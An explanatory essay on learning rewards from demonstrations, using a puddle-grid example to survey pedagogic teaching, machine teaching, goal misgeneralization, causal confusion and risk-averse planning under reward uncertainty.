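Each approach from the left or from below roughly doubles the odds that the expert is averse to puddles, as a single approach did on the shortest routes. Backing away is a rare mistake for either kind of expert, but the averse one is about twice as likely to make it because it has fewer good moves available. The evidence is therefore a ratio of two tiny probabilities, and a learner that also considered whether the expert likes cells near water might conclude something different.

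In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) weigh clarity against the ordinary reward by giving the teacher that reward plus κ times the change in the learner's belief in the truth. If κ = 20, the teacher would walk 20 extra steps to take the learner from certainly wrong to certainly right. The ten-step route is then worth taking, because it gains 2.7 from the clearer message and adds only two steps. A further approach would gain only 1.8 for another two steps.

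The best lesson depends on how the learner thinks experts choose. If it assumes that they choose among whole routes, every dry route has the same likelihood ratio, because a route's length lowers its probability equally under both explanations. The learner therefore stays at about 67% no matter how often the teacher detours toward the puddle.

### What people do when asked to teach

In 2016, Ho and colleagues tested whether people change their paths in this way. In their first experiment, 59 participants walked to one of three goals on a small grid. Entering the goal was enough to identify it, but participants showing a partner the goal still preferred paths that someone heading to another goal would be unlikely to take. They took such paths on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for participants just doing the task.

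The second experiment more closely resembles the puddle example. The grid had white tiles, which were always safe, and a yellow goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan were each either safe or deducted 2 points per step, which makes eight possible reward functions. All 58 participants first practised, then crossed the grid once for each reward function, knowing which colours were safe. Half just earned points. The other half also learned that another person would watch their path, cross a different grid and earn them a bonus.

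| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Times a participant revisited a cell | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of coloured tiles after first stepping on one | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The teachers took detours to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They lost no points for taking steps, so the experiment didn't measure how many points they would give up to be clearer.

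Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to maximum likelihood IRL, the algorithm that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had run on the puddle grid. The algorithm assumes that the expert is just doing the task, yet it came closer to the true rewards when it learned from the teachers. The researchers prevented it from assigning a positive weight to any coloured tile. Without that limit, it might have inferred from a loop over a safe colour that the colour itself was rewarding.

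Human learners benefit too. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed the 464 recorded paths to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Watching a teacher's path multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5. Being told that the demonstrator was trying to teach multiplied them by only 1.14, though it raised people's confidence about as much as a teacher's path did.

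### Teaching as a game for two

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, with no separate reward for teaching or learning. The paper proves that the best demonstration in such a game is not always what the expert would do alone.

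Their proof uses a person who wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone with θ = 0.49 who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

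In general, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), and one of each leads to 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

A simulation tested the same idea on a grid whose cells had rewards built from 3 or 10 features. A simulated person moved first while the robot watched, and the robot then acted alone from a random cell. The ordinary expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, which taught the robot little about anywhere else. The teacher chose a path τ by maximising

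$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

Here φ(τ) lists the features the path collects, and θ now stands for the reward weights. φ_θ is the list the robot would expect from a noisily optimal expert with those weights, and η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to match it. In one example, the teacher visited both rewarding areas instead of one. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost less reward when it learned from the teacher than when it learned from the expert, and it estimated the weights more accurately.

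The robot learned best when it expected the teacher's behaviour to be moderately noisy. If it expected random behaviour, it could learn nothing from any path. If it expected perfection, many reward functions led to the same path and the teacher had no way to separate them. For example, the teacher can't use the ten-step route on map A with a learner that expects perfection, because a perfect expert wouldn't take that route at either *c* = 0 or *c* = 3.

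Finding the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version of the problem in which the person and the robot both learn near-optimal strategies through repeated interaction.

### The fewest demonstrations that will do

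Machine teaching is the problem of finding the smallest set of examples that leads a given learner to the right answer. For IRL, that means choosing demonstrations that shrink the consistent set as quickly as possible. A teacher who already knows *c* needs fewer demonstrations than an observer who has to search for it. With *c* = 2.7, the observer who chose the maps needed five walks to narrow *c* to between 2.5 and 2.75. A teacher can establish the same range with two of those walks, the detour that proves *c* ≥ 2.5 and the wet walk that proves *c* ≤ 2.75.

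Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, keep the map fixed and choose where the demonstration starts. Their algorithm draws random reward weights, counts how many are consistent with each possible demonstration, and picks the demonstration with the lowest count. On a map with two kinds of ground, one demonstration was enough to teach that both had the same reward, and one was enough to teach that dark ground had a lower reward. Both demonstrations started where the short and long ways around were almost equally good. Learners shown optimal walks from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations.

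In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) use a six-cell grid with one grey cell to show how much a demonstration's starting point matters. Like the dry walk on map A, one demonstration avoids the grey cell but leaves open the possibility that grey and white cells are equally bad. When the same expert starts in the top right corner instead, its path reveals everything the full policy would.

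They also found a flaw in measuring progress by the volume of the remaining set. If a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions from the same cell, the learner obtains an equation between the weights. The remaining set is then flat and has no volume, although it may still contain very different reward functions. Brown and Niekum's algorithm counts inequalities instead:

1. Find the inequalities that the teacher's full policy places on the reward weights, and delete any that follow from the others.
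2. For each possible starting point, work out which of these inequalities a demonstration would establish.
3. Choose the demonstration that establishes the most new ones, and repeat until none is missing.

On 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features, this method took about 17 state-action pairs and one second per grid, and its policies chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. The most careful version of the volume method stopped after about eight pairs, took nearly three hours, and chose a wrong action in 19% of states.

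Optimal demonstrations, however well chosen, can't reveal more about the reward than the full policy does. On map A the full policy shows only that *c* ≥ 0, so a teacher who wants to convey more has to use a demonstration that isn't optimal, such as the ten-step route, or use a different map.

People rarely choose the best starting points for teaching without guidance. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to teach one of four tasks by choosing starting points, and only 5 of the 40 who received no guidance chose an optimal set. The other 40 were told to look for places with several good alternatives, and 17 of them chose an optimal set. The advice helped most clearly when dark ground carried a penalty, where nobody succeeded without it and four out of ten did with it.

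More recent studies suggest that people can learn to teach. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance based on machine teaching, with eight demonstrations per skill. Robot learning improved by 89% on the skill people had practised and by 70% on skills they hadn't. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) tested augmented-reality training in a controlled study of 20 novices. Robots that learned from the trained group succeeded 63 percentage points more often at moving blocks. Two months later, on a new obstacle-avoidance task with several valid solutions, the advantage was still 24 points. These robots learned policies, so the study doesn't test whether a robot could infer why the teachers chose their paths.

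A willing teacher can still forget to convey something. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who demonstrates carrying coffee across a table while concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes a laptop at varying distances, and the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind how close it gets or wasn't paying attention. In the paper's model, the demonstrations depend only on the product of a feature's weight and the attention the person gives it, so either one could be close to zero.

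Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names them in plain language and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and with a real robot arm, this method recovered rewards better than random requests did. On map B, though, variation would be a poor guide, because a good walker enters no puddles whether or not they are paying attention to them. If the robot asked about puddles anyway, the teacher would at least know what to show.

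### When a coincidence looks like a message

A learner can draw much stronger conclusions if it knows that the expert is teaching. On map A, a teacher who was indifferent to puddles would walk through them to show that they don't matter. A dry walk from an ideal teacher therefore proves that the teacher wants to avoid puddles, while the same walk from an expert who is just crossing the grid is only weak evidence. But 34 of the 70 shortest routes are dry, and an indifferent expert who isn't teaching may take any of them. A pedagogic learner, which assumes that the expert is teaching, would then wrongly become certain that the expert dislikes puddles.

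*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses nearly the same example, in which a person walks on pavement and a robot has to infer whether grass is allowed. It asks whether wrongly assuming that the person is teaching does more harm than wrongly assuming that they are not. For map A, we can score each learner by the squared difference between the probability it assigns to the expert being averse to puddles and the truth (1 or 0), averaged over equal numbers of averse and indifferent experts.

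| Average squared error | Expert is teaching | Expert is just walking |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Pedagogic learner | 0 | 0.24 |

Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary walker costs much less than the reverse. Milli and Dragan prove that this holds in any game in which the person and the robot share the same payoff:

- A literal learner does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary walker, because the teacher chooses paths to help that learner.
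- With an ordinary walker, a literal learner does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because its assumption is correct.

The literal learner with a teacher therefore does at least as well as the pedagogic learner with an ordinary walker. But which learner is the better choice also depends on how many experts are teaching. On map A, the pedagogic learner has the lower average error if more than about 60% of experts are teaching.

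Real teachers also differ from the model. Milli and Dragan tested both learners on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal learner did slightly better, though the difference was not significant. The pedagogic model described only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. In simulations where the other 30% just did the task, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. That drop explains only part of the result, because with 90% accuracy the pedagogic learner would still have beaten the literal one.

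Human observers seem less vulnerable. In the 2020 experiment, Ho and colleagues told some observers that a demonstrator was teaching when the demonstrator had only been doing the task. Expecting a lesson helped observers slightly, and the researchers found no sign that this benefit changed when the expectation was false.

Language models can be slow to stop assuming that a speaker means more than they say. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested them with incomplete verbal instructions from a speaker who meant only what was said. Even when feedback suggested that inferring unstated meaning was probably wrong, Claude kept doing so in 92% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%.

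Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue for the pedagogic assumption on the grounds that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. Suppose the true goal has *k* best options, and all of these are also among the *m* best options for another goal. If the robot starts with probability *b* for the true goal, seeing one of the shared options can raise it to at most

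$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}.$$

On map A, *k* = 34 and *m* = 70, which again gives 67% when *b* is one half. If *b* is below 33%, the robot still rates indifference as more likely after any shortest dry route. In their block-building example, a literal robot that starts with a probability above two-thirds on the wrong shape will build it whatever the person does. A pedagogic robot treats the same move as a signal and changes its plan. This helps a person who is trying to guide the robot, but not someone who is unaware that the robot is watching.

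A compromise is to assign a probability *t* to the expert being a teacher. If averse and indifferent experts are equally likely to teach, the likelihood ratio for a dry route on map A becomes 2.06/(1 − *t*). At *t* = ½, a dry walk raises the probability of aversion from 50% to 80%. Milli and Dragan tried a similar mixture on the coloured-tile data. The mixture predicted the teachers' paths far better than either pure model, but the learner that used it inferred their rewards no better than the pedagogic learner did.

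## What should a machine do on a new map while both readings are open?

A machine may have to choose a route for the expert before it knows whether the expert minds puddles. Suppose the new map is map C with an extra wall that lengthens the dry route to eight steps. The wet route still takes four steps and enters one puddle. The machine has seen only a dry walk on map A and considers two puddle costs possible, *c* = 0 and *c* = 10.

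| Route | Cost to the expert if *c* = 0 | Cost to the expert if *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wet, 4 steps | 4 | 14 |
| Dry, 8 steps | 8 | 8 |

The expert loses 6 if the machine wades when the expert is averse to puddles, and 4 if it goes around when the expert is indifferent. If the expert is averse with probability *p*, the wet route has an average total penalty of 4 + 10*p*, compared with 8 for the dry route, so the dry route is better when *p* is above 0.4. Because wading by mistake loses more than going around by mistake, the machine should go around when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.5, even though indifference is more likely.

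A machine can make this calculation only if it represents both readings as possible. Many trained systems instead end up with just one, and either one performs equally well in training.

### Features that never varied in training

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Only the coin gave a reward, but running to the end of the level earned the same reward as looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

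Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. They compare it to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability, the kind of ambiguity in the puddle example. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how often an agent picks up the coin just by running into it. The trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

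Each agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor and the critic had learned different wrong goals. When the researchers let agents pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times.

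In another test, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward gave no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference came from the network and the learning algorithm.

A little variety in training helps a lot. Agents became much better at pursuing the coin when just 2% of the training levels placed it randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that an agent may learn either of two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation.

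Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that the failure can also occur when situations that separate the goals are merely rare. Suppose 1% of the training maps are like the one above and the rest are like map B. Under a puddle-averse expert's reward, an agent that ignores puddles then falls 6 short of the best possible score on one map in a hundred, or 0.06 per map on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.1 of the best possible average, the agent may never learn to avoid puddles.

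One remedy is to train on the maps where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy, which here are those where the shortest path crosses a puddle. In grid-world experiments, this worked better than training on random maps, although some agents still learned the wrong goal. But the trainer has to know the right reward on those maps, and a machine can't infer it from demonstrations in which every shortest path was dry.

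Copying the expert doesn't avoid the problem. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe a program that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the expert brakes, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the expert's recorded actions well but drives badly, because the light only comes on after someone brakes.

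They call this causal misidentification, and one symptom is that extra information makes the imitator perform worse. They cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which programs that were given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than programs that weren't, but averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved and lists recent examples, including robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

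### Language models as learners and as experts

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, trained one language model on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both models on those preferences, and each model generalised to the value in its own documents. The cheese preferences are like the dry walk, and the documents act like a prior. The paper explains that demonstrations can leave the intended generalisation underspecified, especially when it involves complex principles.

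Models also generalise when nobody gives them a reason. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a finding by Terry (2026) that fine-tuning on preferences about sports teams changed a model's political beliefs on unrelated topics.

Other researchers treat the language model as the expert and try to infer its rewards. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to write less toxic text and applied IRL to the models' output. For the smaller model they obtained 60 reward functions, one from each pass of the algorithm. Eight of these distinguished toxic from non-toxic text similarly well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Part of this difference may be only in scale and zero point, which wouldn't affect behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues consider the variety a strength, because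 a practitioner can choose among the reward functions or combine them.

Training on a poorly determined reward can do harm. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) kept a probability distribution over a model's reward weights and updated it over five rounds of evidence. They then trained another model on the average weights. With the weights from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing repetitive text that lost the topic and broke off. With weights from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with training on the true reward.

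The uncertainty in Bou and colleagues' rewards also rose on text unlike the training examples, with a correlation of 0.989. A machine on a new map needs this kind of warning. But the high correlation comes partly from the method itself, because uncertainty about a weight adds more uncertainty to the reward when the feature it multiplies is larger.

Newer methods don't remove the ambiguity. *IR³* (2026) infers a reward by comparing a model's answers before and after training on human feedback, and acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025) criticises earlier reconstructions for the same ambiguity and tries to narrow the set of possible rewards by concentrating on failures.

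### How sure must the machine be before it goes around?

If the machine does treat both readings as possible, its choice depends on the rule it follows. The table applies several rules to the two routes above.

| Rule | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Act on the most probable explanation | goes around if *p* is above 50% |
| Minimise the average cost | goes around if *p* is above 40% |
| Minimise a mix of 90% average cost and 10% tail cost | goes around if *p* is above 33% |
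| Minimise an equal mix of the two | goes around if *p* is above 3.8% |
| Minimise the tail cost | goes around if *p* is above 2% |
| Minimise the worst possible cost | goes around if *p* is above zero |
| Ask, if a question costs as much as one step | asks if *p* is between 17% and 75%, wades below that and goes around above it |

The tail cost is the average over the worst 5% of cases, weighted by their probability.

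A machine that acts on the most probable explanation ignores how bad each mistake would be. If it starts with a 30% probability that the expert dislikes puddles, seeing the expert stay dry on map A raises that to 47%. Indifference is still more likely, so the machine wades, at an average cost of 8.7, compared with 8 for going around.

A single reward estimate can also be meaningless for something the expert never encountered. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, introduce this problem with the example of a robot whose demonstrations contain no water. Their experiment used mud in a simulated village. A person drove the robot almost entirely on asphalt in an area without mud, and the robot then had to cross other areas with mud.

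Maximum entropy IRL gave asphalt a weight of 0.567, grass −0.304 and mud exactly 0, so the robot preferred mud to grass. The training map had no mud, so mud's weight had no effect on the fit and stayed at its starting value. When the expert could have entered a puddle but didn't, the same method keeps increasing the penalty for that puddle.

Ellis and colleagues' own method keeps a probability distribution over 64 reward functions, each of which gives every terrain a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. If the uncertainty about a terrain is above a threshold, the method uses the lowest weight for it. Otherwise, it uses the average. The results below are averages over five runs. All reward functions started out equally likely, except those that value all terrains alike.

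| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in mud, maximum entropy IRL | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| Time in mud, their method | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Path length, maximum entropy IRL | 327 | 267 | 465 |
| Path length, their method | 336 | 436 | 455 |

Avoiding mud made the path 63% longer in the second test and slightly shorter in the third. A prior that ranked the terrains cut the time in mud to 6% in the first test.

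However, the cautious part of the method was never used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold for caution was 0.99 and the uncertainty about mud was 0.981, so the robot used average weights for every terrain. The experiment is therefore evidence for averaging over rewards, not for assuming the worst. Mud's average weight was low partly because the permitted weights (−2, −1, 0 and 1) themselves average −0.5. With a threshold of 0.95, the method would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2, and the robot would have treated them as equally bad.

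### Guarding against the worst reward

A machine that minimises the average cost considers only the mean of *c*. Suppose one machine is certain that *c* = 3, while another gives *c* = 0 a probability of 97% and *c* = 100 a probability of 3%. Both have a mean of 3, so both wade, although the second has a 3% chance of costing the expert 96 more than necessary.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) make this point about averages and plan for the worst case instead. They study hand-written rewards. In their example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She checks her reward function on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then has to cross maps where 5% of the cells are lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

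Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward function as evidence of what Alice wants on the maps she had in mind. If her true weights are *w*\*, the probability that she writes the weights *w̃* is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\,E[\,w^*\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

Here ξ is the path the robot takes on the training map *M̃* when it follows the written weights, φ(ξ) lists the features along that path, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. There is no lava on the training map, so she is equally likely to write this reward whatever lava is worth to her. One of the paper's approximations treats the written reward as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that reward produces on the training map. The robot therefore can't infer the value of lava from the written reward, just as *c* can't be inferred from a walk on a map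 without puddles.

The robot samples reward functions from the resulting distribution and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. It reliably avoided lava when it could detect each type of terrain directly. In a harder version, it received 50 numbers for each cell and had no separate indicator for lava. It still avoided lava if Alice had fitted her reward to those numbers. It did worse if a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target and Alice based her reward on the labels. The labels are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so the robot had more difficulty finding weights on those numbers that explained the behaviour on the training map.

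Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards are only meaningful relative to one another. In the puddle example, suppose the machine scores both routes relative to the dry one. Going around then always scores 0, while wading may gain 4 or lose 6, so the machine goes around. If it scores them relative to the wet route instead, wading always scores 0, while going around may lose 4 or gain 6, so the machine wades. Choosing by average reward avoids this problem, because changing the reference point shifts both routes' averages by the same amount.

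Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points. If the reference is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Using the average features of the training behaviour worked best, and it makes the robot fall back on acting as it would have in training. They attribute this result to the similarity between their training and test maps and expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

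### Trading average cost against tail cost

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user decide how cautious the machine should be. Their method chooses the policy π that maximises

$$\lambda\,E[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)],$$

where ψ(π, *R*) is how well the policy does if the reward function is *R*. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst cases, which are the worst 5% when α = 0.95. With λ = 1 the machine considers only the average, and with λ = 0 only the tail. In the table of rules, the two mixes have λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5.

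The test used a grid with white and red cells. A single demonstration stays on white, which suggests some preference for white but leaves the size of the penalty for red open. The machine then has to act in a corner of the grid that the demonstration doesn't cover, where the shortest way out leads through red. Across 2,000 sampled reward functions, the policy with the best average takes the shortcut. Even the policy that does best under the least favorable samples crosses a red cell, because white cells may also carry a high penalty and the way around has more of them.

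This can also happen on the puddle map if the penalty for a step is uncertain too. Suppose each step may carry a penalty of 5 instead of 1, with a puddle adding 5.

| | Wet route | Dry route | Expert's 8-step walk on map A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step costs 1, a puddle adds 10 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| A step costs 5, a puddle adds 5 | 25 | 40 | 40 |

The wet route costs at most 25 and the dry route at most 40, so a machine that minimises the worst-case cost takes the wet route. Brown and colleagues' other version subtracts the demonstration's cost under the same reward function. The wet route is then 6 worse or 15 better than the demonstration, depending on the reading, and the dry route is equal to it under both. The dry route now has the better worst case, so the machine takes it. In their experiment, this version also avoided red when λ was small.

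Both versions did better than maximum entropy IRL and an older worst-case method, although the tests were small. The calculation is a linear program, which takes a few hundred seconds to solve for thousands of states. It requires a known model of the environment, but *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) removes that requirement.

### Can a cautious machine still act?

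The main objection to worst-case planning is that it can stop a machine from doing anything useful. A dry walk on map A sets no upper limit on *c*. If the machine guards against every *c* from zero upwards, it will take a thousand-step detour to avoid one puddle, and if there is no dry route it will stay at the start. It treats puddles as forbidden, although the walk gives no particular reason to think they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would keep away from a giant pot of gold. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

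One way to limit this is to minimise the largest possible regret, which counts an unnecessary detour as a loss too. The regret of a route is how much more it costs than the best route for the expert's true *c*. On the map above, the largest possible regret is 6 for wading and 4 for going around, so the machine goes around. If the detour took 12 steps instead of 8, the regrets would be 2 and 8, and the machine would wade. A machine that minimises the worst cost would still go around, because 12 is less than 14. But regret only helps if *c* has an upper limit, because otherwise the regret of wading is unlimited, so someone still has to decide which puddle costs to consider.

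A machine can also be too cautious because it judges each unfamiliar thing separately. Suppose it meets ten unfamiliar kinds of ground on one trip. Each has an independent 3% chance of costing the expert 10, and avoiding each takes four extra steps. If the machine minimises the tail cost of each crossing separately, it avoids all ten and walks 40 extra steps to prevent an average loss of 3. But many of the ten are very unlikely to be harmful at once, so the tail cost of crossing them all is only about 17.5. That is less than the 40 extra steps, so the machine should cross them.

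Hadfield-Menell and colleagues faced the same choice between assuming the worst separately at each step and assuming one worst reward function for the whole path. Assuming the worst at each step is more cautious, and it avoided lava more reliably. They think this is because their robot worked from a limited sample of reward functions, so for the whole path, a single sampled function had to capture the worst value of every terrain at once.

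How much caution is reasonable also depends on the task. Brown and colleagues argue that a car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, while an unfamiliar pattern on the floor poses much less risk to a robot vacuum cleaner. They would express this difference through λ, which the user has to choose because it can't be inferred from the demonstrations.

The machine can also ask the expert. If the expert answers truthfully, the machine always takes the right route, which averages 4 + 4*p* steps, plus however many steps the question counts as. On this map, an answer is worth 6*p* steps when *p* is below 0.4 and 4(1 − *p*) when it is above, so at most 2.4. After one dry walk on map A and an even prior, it is worth about 1.3. A machine that weighs this against the trouble of interrupting the expert won't ask about everything unfamiliar. It should ask more readily when the stakes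 are higher. If an averse expert had *c* = 100, a question that counted as one step would be worthwhile once *p* was above about 1%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to handling badly specified rewards, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) develop the idea. De Haan and colleagues ask the expert only about situations where the candidate explanations disagree most, which takes far fewer questions than a standard method of querying the expert. They also point out that asking isn't always possible, for example when it would put a human driver in danger. In that case, they try out the candidate policies to see which earns the most reward. The puddle machine can't do that, because wading through a puddle doesn't tell it how much the expert minds puddles.
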